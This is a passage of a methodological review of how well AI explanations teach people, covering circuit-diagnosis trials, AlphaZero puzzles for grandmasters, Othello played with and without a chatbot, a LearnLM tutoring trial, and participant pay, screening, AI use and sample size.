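They then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1. This measure is sensible, but it barely penalizes choosing a slightly worse test. A person who always settles for a 3–5 split scores 0.95, so a group could get much better at finding the best test without its average rising much.

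Of the 144 participants recruited online, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also read machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All took three lessons: finding the gates that power only one bulb, working out which gates a test would clear, and comparing two ways of choosing tests. They then answered five questions about circuits, five about water pipes with a single blockage, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipes work just like the circuits, and searching a list is like testing a circuit whose gates are all in one line.

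To catch participants using AI, the researchers hid instructions in the page that would appear only if someone copied the text into a language model. Participants who failed too many of these checks or too many of the comprehension questions could not continue.

The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists), and neither kind of explanation met Michie's criterion. This is the trial's main result because Ai and colleagues had registered these comparisons in advance.

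The explanations may still have helped despite this result. With groups of this size, a trial will usually detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations but often miss a smaller one. Also, before the circuit questions, everyone, including the control group, saw a worked example showing that two particular tests were equally good because, whichever way the test came out, one more would find the fault. This example contained most of the strategy, so the explanations had less to add.

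The results for pipes and lists are also weak evidence about transfer. People can carry over only what they have learned, and neither group with explanations had learned measurably more about circuits than the control group. A fair test of far transfer would start with an explanation that clearly works in the first setting.

Telling people how the settings are related might also help. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of AI systems, such as one that predicts heart disease and one that predicts diabetes. They explained the second system by showing how its weights differed from the first one's. Participants understood the second system's decisions better this way than with separate explanations, although it took more mental effort. Like the hint in the tumour experiments, this method reminds people of the earlier case, but it also shows them how that case maps onto the new one.

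### How much the subgroups can support

Ai and colleagues then looked for groups of people whom the explanations had helped. They split participants by first-trial score into a high group of 56 and a low group of 88. For some comparisons, they also split people by reading time. The table shows how far people with expert explanations outscored the others, in standard deviations.

| Setting | Subgroup | Expert v. examples alone | Expert v. machine-written |
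|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | High starters | 1.08 (p = 0.046) | 0.97 (p = 0.038) |
| Lists | High starters who read for longer | 1.35 (p = 0.046) | 1.31 (p = 0.046) |
| Pipes | High starters who read quickly, difficult questions only | 1.26 (p = 0.052) | 0.93 (p = 0.046) |

Among people who started well on the circuit problems, those given machine-written explanations did no better than those given examples alone (p = 0.75). Ai and colleagues conclude that concise expert explanations help people who start well, and that the machine-written ones were too complex for the task.

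The pattern is interesting but weak evidence. The subgroups that benefited change from row to row. Slow readers benefited with lists, while quick readers benefited with pipes, and only on the harder questions. Splitting the data by starting score (two levels), reading speed (two levels) and question set (all or only the difficult ones) gives eight comparisons in each setting, or 24 in all. About one of the 24 would be significant by chance.

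The subgroups are also small. If the 56 high starters were spread across the three conditions in the same proportions as everyone else, only about 16 read expert explanations and about 16 saw only examples. In groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant difference will look large, and the true effect is probably smaller.

A more serious problem is that the first trial seems to have come after the lessons, so the score that defined a "high starter" could already reflect the explanations. If the expert text confused weaker participants on that first question, they would have fallen into the low group. The high starters who read the expert text would then be only its ablest readers, and they would outscore the other high starters even if the text had taught them nothing. The three conditions had similar proportions of high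 starters, which is somewhat reassuring, but the high starters in each condition could still have differed in ability.

The subgroup results are best treated as a hypothesis for another trial, in which researchers would measure participants' ability before any teaching and choose one comparison in advance.

### What the model judges preferred

The machine-written explanations came from several language models working in sequence. Two models put the learned rules into plain English, and a third, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used that text to write candidate explanations. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini then scored the candidates. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand and picked one for each lesson. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

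The judges preferred these explanations to ones written by a single model without the first step. In a separate comparison, they also preferred the same method's explanations of the island game and the sorting task to the hand-made ones from the earlier trials. Yet people had learned something from the hand-made explanations in the island game, while they showed no benefit from the circuit explanations. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The judges used the experts' short text as a reference answer, so their scores don't show that they preferred the machine's text to it.

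The judges' instructions partly explain why their scores were a poor guide to learning. Ai and colleagues asked them to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, among other qualities. For the third lesson, the expert explanation is 38 words long, and its advice is to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written one gives the same advice in more than 300 words and introduces a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". A judge looking for detail will prefer the machine-written version, even though a learner has to search it for the rule.

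The judges could also miss mistakes. The method in one rejected explanation, counting the gates before and after each test point, gives wrong answers in circuits that branch. The three judges gave the explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10.

The explanation that Ai and colleagues chose for the second lesson appears to have a similar flaw. Its rule is that a successful test clears the gates that get power only from the test point, while gates with other sources of power might still be faulty. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which lights the bulb. If adding power between gates 1 and 3 turns the bulb on, gate 1 must be faulty, and gates 2 and 3 are fine. Under the explanation's rule, gate 3 would remain a suspect because it also gets power from gate 2. The experts' version handles this case correctly. So the machine-written explanations may have failed partly because one of them was wrong,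 not only because they were long.

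## Chess grandmasters, board-game players and pupils: testing without the AI

In the trials with circuits and made-up chemicals, the researchers could state the rule they wanted people to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach leading chess players ideas that nobody had put into words. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The players then took an unassisted test, meaning one without the AI or its explanations. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives each player's scores.

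### From AlphaZero to four grandmasters

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it rated best in a position with others it rated lower. At each step, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, called z⁺ for the better continuation and z⁻ for the worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Each v was a candidate idea, and other positions that met the same condition served as examples of it. To check that an idea was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some examples and tested it on others. Before training, that version had to choose the full program's move less than 20% of the time, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because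 human games accounted for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same ideas, without AlphaZero's continuations.

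Nobody told the players what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together, so the only explanation they received was the moves. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
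| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

On one idea, a player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as using quiet moves to improve one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one of the puzzles from the first phase, the player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero's continuation first put the bishop on a different square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the player had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on its starting square.

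Players improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two. A player who scored lower may still have understood the idea. According to the 2023 version, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, and the journal version lists overthinking as one possible influence on the scores.

Results for single ideas are weak evidence in either direction. Before the teaching, players solved a quarter of the puzzles. A player whose chance of solving each puzzle stayed at one in four would score zero out of four before the teaching and at least two out of four after it about 8% of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce about one such jump among 13 ideas.

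### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The overall gain is more convincing, but less certain than the journal version suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two, so the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain is probably still larger than luck would produce, but by a much smaller margin. If learning had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve about one time in 16.

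A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group of players. After seeing a dozen solutions that look strange to a human, a player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they already look for unusual ideas. They did use a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a particular idea. Without a similar comparison for people, the study can't show that the grandmasters learned these ideas rather than a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. It also can't meet Michie's criterion, because no player studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's continuations.

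The two tests may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers divided the puzzles between them at random, which prevents deliberate bias but doesn't make small sets equally hard. Suppose that a player can already solve four of the eight puzzles on an idea and can't solve the other four. An even random split will put at least three of the solvable puzzles in the later test 24% of the time, and the player's score will then rise by at least two puzzles without any learning. Such differences tend to cancel out over many ideas, but each player saw only three or four.

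Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero also partly measures how well they predict AlphaZero, when the purpose was to teach them something about chess. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its moves are a reasonable answer key, but the 2023 version notes that some puzzles had other moves that were equally good, and a player who found one of those got no credit. AlphaZero places less weight than people do on keeping valuable pieces, so a player who picked up that habit might agree with it more often without playing better.

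A fairer scoring method would use a strong chess program to evaluate every plausible move and give credit for any that is about as good as the best. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so another team could check how many have several good answers. They withheld the players' individual solutions for privacy, so outsiders can't rescore the test. The players also summarised their thinking, which could show whether they chose the right move for the right reason. But a grader would need a description of the idea to compare these summaries with, and the researchers found the ideas hard to describe without oversimplifying.

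Even a study with very few players could include the missing comparison. Suppose two grandmasters solve puzzles on the same four ideas. One then studies AlphaZero's continuations for ideas 1 and 2, the other studies them for ideas 3 and 4, and both solve new puzzles on all four. Practice and a greater willingness to play strange moves should raise a player's scores on all four ideas, while learning the ideas should raise scores most on the two the player studied. Some improvement on the other two would be natural, since the earlier version of AlphaZero also got better at random positions after training on one idea. With more players, the researchers could use each puzzle before the teaching for half of them and after it for the other half. Schut and colleagues instead gave each player different ideas, because the players had little time and nobody knew in advance which ideas people could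 learn.

### Othello with and without help

A person can also do well with an AI's help and be no better without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with people recruited online, who played the closing stages of Othello against a computer. Othello players trap each other's discs to turn them their own colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. During the first game, 111 people could chat with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, and another 100 played without it. Everyone then played two more games without AI help, from positions with similar themes but different best opening moves. One theme was resisting a move that captures many discs but gives the opponent a corner.

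Li and colleagues gave the model the best next move each time, to make bad advice less likely to affect the results. The model could coach people through the position or just name the move if they asked. In the first game, people with the AI averaged 27.3 discs at the end, and people without it averaged 21.5. In the later games, the people who had used the AI were ahead by only 0.25 discs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to +1.09. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of their advantage in the first game. Yet they rated their success in the later games higher than the other group did, at 2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale.

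The two groups may have differed, because people with the AI had to send it at least five messages. This requirement could have excluded less patient players, which would tend to make the AI group look better in the later games.

Among the 97 people who had the AI and finished every game, scores with and without help had a correlation of −0.307 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.48 to −0.11). The relationship is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 29 people who did well with help, 11 also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with help. A researcher who used assisted scores to measure understanding would have tended to rank people who understood less above those who understood more.

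On average, people who had the AI's help did about as well alone as people who never had it, so the correlation doesn't mean that the help made them worse. It probably reflects how they used it. One player, whose first message was "where?!", followed by "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs and then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. That player lost the assisted game with 19 discs but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study, and still called the assistant unhelpful.

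Li and colleagues chose these players as extreme cases, but the whole group showed the same tendency. People who often asked for a move did better with help (a correlation of 0.375) and worse without it (−0.22). People who often explained their own thinking to the AI did better alone (0.36), and an earlier study of Connect Four with 139 people also found this. But the researchers didn't assign people to talk to the AI in a particular way, and they had only rough measures of people's prior skill. Those who explained their thinking may already have been paying closer attention to the board.

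### Maths pupils and their next topic

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils did maths on a website run by Eedi, an education company. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 received written hints and the other 74 received tutoring by online chat. For each chat session, the website chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved 74% of them without changes.

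After the help, pupils tried the same question again. Those who went on to the next unit started a new topic that built on the previous one. Its first question tested whether they could use what they had learned. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Help after a mistake | Right on the retry | Right on the next unit | Cases in the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 64.5% | 53.3% | 2,385 |
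| Human tutor | 92.3% | 61.7% | 376 |
| Supervised AI tutor | 93.8% | 66.8% | 328 |
| None needed | – | 69.8% | 6,907 |

On the retry, pupils in both tutoring groups were right more than 90% of the time, so there was little room for one group to do better. A pupil could also pass the retry by remembering the answer they had just reached with the tutor. The next unit was a more demanding test. After adjusting for pupils' earlier performance, the LearnLM Team estimated success rates there of 66.2% with the supervised AI and 60.7% with human tutors. The difference is 5.5 points, and the analysis gives a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval). The team estimated a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better. This is promising, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

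The figures for the next unit leave out pupils who didn't reach it the same day. Pupils reached it after 328 of the supervised AI's 467 tutoring sessions (70%) and 376 of the human tutors' 504 (75%). That gap could be chance, but tutors also reported that some pupils became frustrated with LearnLM's persistent questions. If struggling pupils were more likely to give up after those sessions, the AI's success rate would look too high. In the most extreme case, matching the human tutors' 75% would have added about 20 cases, all of them failures, and lowered the AI's unadjusted figure from 66.8% to about 63%.

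Comparing tutoring with written hints is less reliable than comparing the two kinds of tutor, because the same pupils received both kinds of tutoring but mostly different pupils received hints. The researchers also counted a session as a hint if the pupil cancelled it before the first message, which may have moved some of the least patient pupils into the hint group. However, tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial may have underestimated the difference between LearnLM and ordinary human tutoring.

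### Testing again later

The LearnLM Team describe the next-unit result as evidence of durable learning, but they counted only pupils who started the next unit on the same day. Li and colleagues also tested people immediately, and say they therefore make no claim about lasting learning. A delayed test asks people to solve new problems days or weeks later, without using the AI or seeing the explanation again.

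Yan and Gašević (2026) argue in *Agentivism*, a theory of learning with AI, that good work done with an AI is no longer enough to show that someone has learned. They say the person must later be able to explain, adapt or apply the work with less support. An immediate unassisted test removes the support but doesn't show whether the ability lasts.

The delay before testing can change which explanation looks better. Suppose one letter about the lender's software gives readers a quick procedure, and another explains why debt matters. Readers of the first letter might predict 80% of new loans correctly on the day and 55% a month later, while readers of the second score 70% and then 65%. A researcher who tested only on the first day would choose the first letter, even though its readers did worse after a month.

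If a study includes a delayed test, some participants should take only that test, because taking an earlier one is itself practice. The comparison group has to return for it too, because pupils go on having lessons and chess players go on studying. Researchers should report how many people in each group did not return, since those who learned least may be the least willing to take another test.

A low score after a month can mean that people understood the explanation but forgot it. To check this, the tester can give them a short time to reread it, and give the same amount of time to people who have never seen it. If the first group then scores much higher, they had kept some of what they learned.

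A delayed test could also help to distinguish grandmasters' learning of the particular ideas from a general readiness to look for strange moves. If that readiness came only from having just seen a dozen odd solutions, it should fade after a few weeks of ordinary chess. Players who had learned the ideas should still do better on new puzzles about them than on equally hard puzzles about ideas they had never studied.

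## Who takes part, what they are paid and how many are needed

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves because they already knew chess very well. Most people would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

Readers differ in what they know about the subject, AI systems and the kind of explanation they are shown. A loan officer knows about borrowers, while a data scientist knows about models and has probably seen feature attributions before. An online worker may know little about either borrowers or models, and so is a better stand-in for Ana than for her bank manager.

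### Experts and novices

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, studied the effect of subject knowledge by varying the material. Their 96 participants saw example-based explanations of how a neural network classified handwritten digits. Some digits were familiar, and others were in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity changed how long people took, how correct they thought the classifications were and how helpful they found the explanations. These measures are not comprehension scores, but they suggest that results from testing explanations on familiar pictures may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

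Rong and colleagues describe two experiments in which expertise changed how well people performed with an AI. In one, novices benefited from seeing the important features and experts from seeing examples. In the other, explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. If a study had equal numbers of novices who gained 10 points and experts who lost 10, the average change would be zero, and the explanations would appear to have had no effect.

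Knowing about AI doesn't stop people from misreading an explanation. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched robots cross a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch supplies. One robot explained its actions only with numbers. People with an AI background associated the numbers with logical reasoning, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. People without that background reasoned that a robot they couldn't understand must be intelligent. By contrast, in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), lay people reported understanding the explanations well, but the explanations did not significantly raise their trust.

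Experts and lay people may also want different things from an explanation. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), lay people treated explanations as their only source of knowledge about the model's output, and mostly found them insufficient. Experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and judged whether the model fitted real life. If researchers used a questionnaire to ask both groups whether the explanation had helped, the answers would mean different things.

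Students are easy to recruit, but they often have unusual skills, such as the programming knowledge that helped in the trial with made-up chemicals. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, recommend asking participants about their technical background, because people who have one may already know how to read heatmaps and importance scores. Without this information, a researcher can't tell whether lay users would do as well.

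### Mostly Western participants

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies that asked people about AI explanations. Ninety-nine did not report which country or region the participants came from. Of the other 107 studies, 87 (81%) had only Western participants. Yet 75 of the 107 drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Westerners.

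A paper needed only one sweeping sentence to count among the 75, so the figure partly measures careless writing. It also doesn't show that the results would fail elsewhere. There is still reason for concern because psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often point to circumstances and social roles. They might say, for example, that a nurse helped a patient because it is her job.

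Those experiments were about people's behaviour, and Peters and Carman found no study that tested whether the difference carries over to explanations of AI. If it does, it could affect explain-back. A participant who is asked why the software refused Ana might answer that a bank has to protect its savers from bad loans. That is a reasonable answer about the bank's role, but it would score nothing if the rubric gives marks for mentioning the weight on debt. The tester can reduce this risk by asking specifically how the software reached its decision.

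### What the pay rewards

Participants in the heatmap experiment received £3 whatever they scored, so someone who guessed from the start earned as much as someone who worked out the rule, and probably finished sooner. The researchers had expected the study to take 20 minutes, but the median participant took just over 12. Flat pay may be one reason why many people who saw accurate heatmaps scored near chance, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary the pay.

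The alternative is a bonus for right answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, most often for performance, and researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount. One study paid $1 for finishing and another $5 for scoring above 65%. This bonus gives people no reason to aim for a much higher score, or to keep trying once they are too far behind to earn it. Another study paid 5 cents for each right answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one.

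*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual bonus rewards a correct final answer however the person reached it. Suppose a tester pays 5p for each correct prediction of the lender's decisions on 100 loans. Someone using common sense alone gets 80 right and earns £4.00, while someone who studies the letter carefully gets 95 right and earns £4.75. The extra 75p might take ten minutes' work. If the tester chooses loans on which common sense is right only half the time, ignoring the letter earns £2.50, so studying it is worth an extra £2.25. Choosing cases that block the task knowledge shortcut therefore also gives people more reason to read the letter.

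*When Thinking Pays Off* tried a similar approach for decisions made with AI advice. One of its schemes concentrated the bonus budget on cases where the AI's confidence was below 50%, because human input is most valuable there.

Few studies have varied pay to measure its effect. Among those that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, one found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on an AI. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust within the limited range it tested. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly, and neither over-reliance nor trust is a measure of comprehension.

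The right payment scheme depends on what the study is testing. A generous bonus suits a test of whether people *can* understand an explanation when they try. In a test of whether busy customers *will* understand it, the bonus may make the explanation look better than it is, because a customer like Ana isn't paid to read her letter.

### Screening and exclusions

Researchers usually screen online workers by their approval rate, the share of past submissions that other researchers accepted. Workers in the heatmap experiment needed a 98% approval rate, a university degree and residence in Britain or the United States. Approval rates are a weak filter because a careless worker can probably keep a high one. In a study of more than 700,000 submissions to Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, researchers approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions.

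Attention checks during a study remove more people. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) recruited 614 people on Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 99%, for a lesson followed by an unassisted test. Only 315 passed its attention and authenticity checks. The paper suggests that automated participants caused much of the loss, but this is doubtful because a person can fail an attention check too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that two researchers were criticized for assuming that failed checks meant bots. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), which also recruited on Prolific in early 2026, excluded one participant for automated responding and kept 1,395.

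Excluding participants can also make equally good explanations appear to differ. Suppose half of all participants are careful and score 80%, and half are careless and score 50%, whichever explanation they see. Both explanations should average 65%. But if one explanation is long, and every careless reader fails a check hidden in it and is excluded, its average will rise to 80%, while the other explanation, whose check everyone passes, will still average 65%. The heatmap experiment avoided this by turning away people who failed the comprehension check twice before it assigned anyone to a group. When a check has to come later, researchers should report how many people each group lost and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

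Total time is a poor guide to effort, since a person may leave the page open while doing something else. It is more useful to record how long each person has the explanation on screen, and to decide before collecting data what minimum time is acceptable.

### Participants who use AI

A participant may ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers, or hand the whole study to an AI agent. Handing over the whole study still seems rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, but about 16% of 400 from a 13th. Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, gives matching figures in an open letter and names Amazon Mechanical Turk as the exception. He says the flagged responses looked more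 like old-fashioned scripted bots than like agents built on language models.

These low figures may rise. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that free software running on a personal computer could complete a survey about as well as commercial agents, for little more than the cost of electricity. No single check caught every agent they tried. Free-text answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did, which is a reason to include an explain-back question even in a study that relies on predictions.

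Help from a chatbot is more common, but estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports one laboratory's experience. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey with written answers and recorded what people pasted into it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records.

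| Source | What counted as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* | Submissions with evidently AI-written answers | Up to 45% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific, 2025 | Pasting in outside text, or admitting AI use | 8% of 50 people |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk, 2025 | The same | 84% of 49 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

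The 1% figure is the best evidence about online research as a whole, because Sehgal and colleagues saw what people had asked ChatGPT. It is probably too low for an explain-back study, because it covers every kind of task, including many with nothing to write, and leaves out other chatbots, which most of these people also used. Five percent of workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. ChatGPT use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so a generous bonus may encourage people to consult a chatbot instead of the explanation.

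Participants can use AI on multiple-choice tests too. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and about half involved knowledge or reasoning, including reading comprehension. Researchers almost always paid for assisted work, including in all 60 decided cases where the instructions were known to forbid AI.

Using AI can directly raise a participant's explain-back score. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected were written with AI had a median of 31 words, against 12 for the rest, and mentioned four themes instead of one. They also resembled one another more. A grader who counts the steps and details a person mentions, as in the spreadsheet study, would give such answers high marks. But about 41 of the 46 people under suspicion came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is partly between people recruited from two websites. This difference in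 recruitment may also explain why the suspected users did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% against 91%), although chatbots could answer it easily.

AI use can also hide a real difference between explanations. Suppose 60% of the people who read one explanation can explain it back, compared with 40% for another, and every AI-written answer passes. If 10% of each group use AI, the pass rates become 64% and 46%, which is still a clear gap. If 80% use it, the rates become 92% and 88%. AI use can create a false difference when one explanation is text and the other is a heatmap. People may find the text easier to copy into a chatbot, which would make it seem easier to understand.

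Discarding answers because they read like a chatbot's could remove the participants who explain best. The judgments of Xu and Malkin's two raters differed from the pasting records for 17 people, and most of those they wrongly suspected were on Prolific. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI lowered the number of suspects from four in 50 to none, though this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of people then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

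Participants in the experiments with house prices and fat content joined through Mechanical Turk before chatbots were widely available, so this problem doesn't affect the results. Anyone repeating the experiments should recruit elsewhere.

### How many people

Of the 220 studies in the 2023 review by Peters and Carman, 194 gave no reason for their number of participants. The heatmap experiment did give one, and its calculation shows what can go wrong even with careful planning. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the smallest gap between two groups that a study will usually detect is:

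gap = 2.487 × √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* assumed a standard deviation of .173, which is correct if every score between 35% and 95% is equally likely, but the actual standard deviations were different.

| | Standard deviations | People | Detectable gap |
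|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | .173 and .173 | 50 and 50 | 8.6 points |
| 100% and 85% accurate heatmaps | .237 and .179 | 51 and 51 | 10.3 points |
| 70% and 55% accurate heatmaps | .131 and .125 | 50 and 48 | 6.4 points |

The wider spread helps explain why the comparison between the two groups with the best heatmaps was inconclusive. If the 6.6-point gap between them was the true difference, the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 125 people in each group.

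The spread was wide because some people grasped the rule and the rest guessed. Suppose that 45% of a group would get 90% of such questions right and the other 55% would get half right. The difference between the two kinds of people adds 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.4² = 0.0396 to the variance, and luck on a 20-question test adds about 0.0089. The standard deviation is the square root of the total, or 0.22, close to the 0.237 the researchers observed.

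Asking more questions would therefore have helped very little. With 40 questions instead of 20, the variance due to luck would have halved, but the standard deviation would have fallen only from .22 to .21. The experiment needed more people. A researcher who expects some people to grasp a rule and others to miss it should plan for a wide spread of scores. The spread is greatest when about half of them succeed.

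An average can hide large differences between readers. If everyone who reads one letter predicts 70% of loans correctly, while half the readers of another letter predict 90% and the other half predict 50%, both letters average 70%. But a lender that needs staff who can predict at least 80% could use none of the first letter's readers and half of the second's. Researchers should therefore show every person's score and report how many people reached a threshold chosen in advance.

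Studies that count how many people pass also need large groups. Detecting a fall from 45% to 30% in the share who grasp the rule takes about 125 people per group. One way to reach that number is to compare fewer explanations, perhaps after screening them with the kind of simulation that *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes.

Another way is to show every explanation to every participant, as about 30% of the studies surveyed by Rong and colleagues did. Each person's results are then compared with their own, which removes much of the spread in the data. But this works badly when all the explanations concern the same rule, because someone who has worked out the rule from the first heatmap will still know it when they see the second.

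Experts are too scarce for groups of 125. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. If all five radiologists understood an explanation, up to 45% of radiologists could still misunderstand it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 14 medical professionals understood, the limit would be 19%. Studies this small can reveal a misunderstanding nobody had expected, and interviews with the few experts available may be more useful than an average score.
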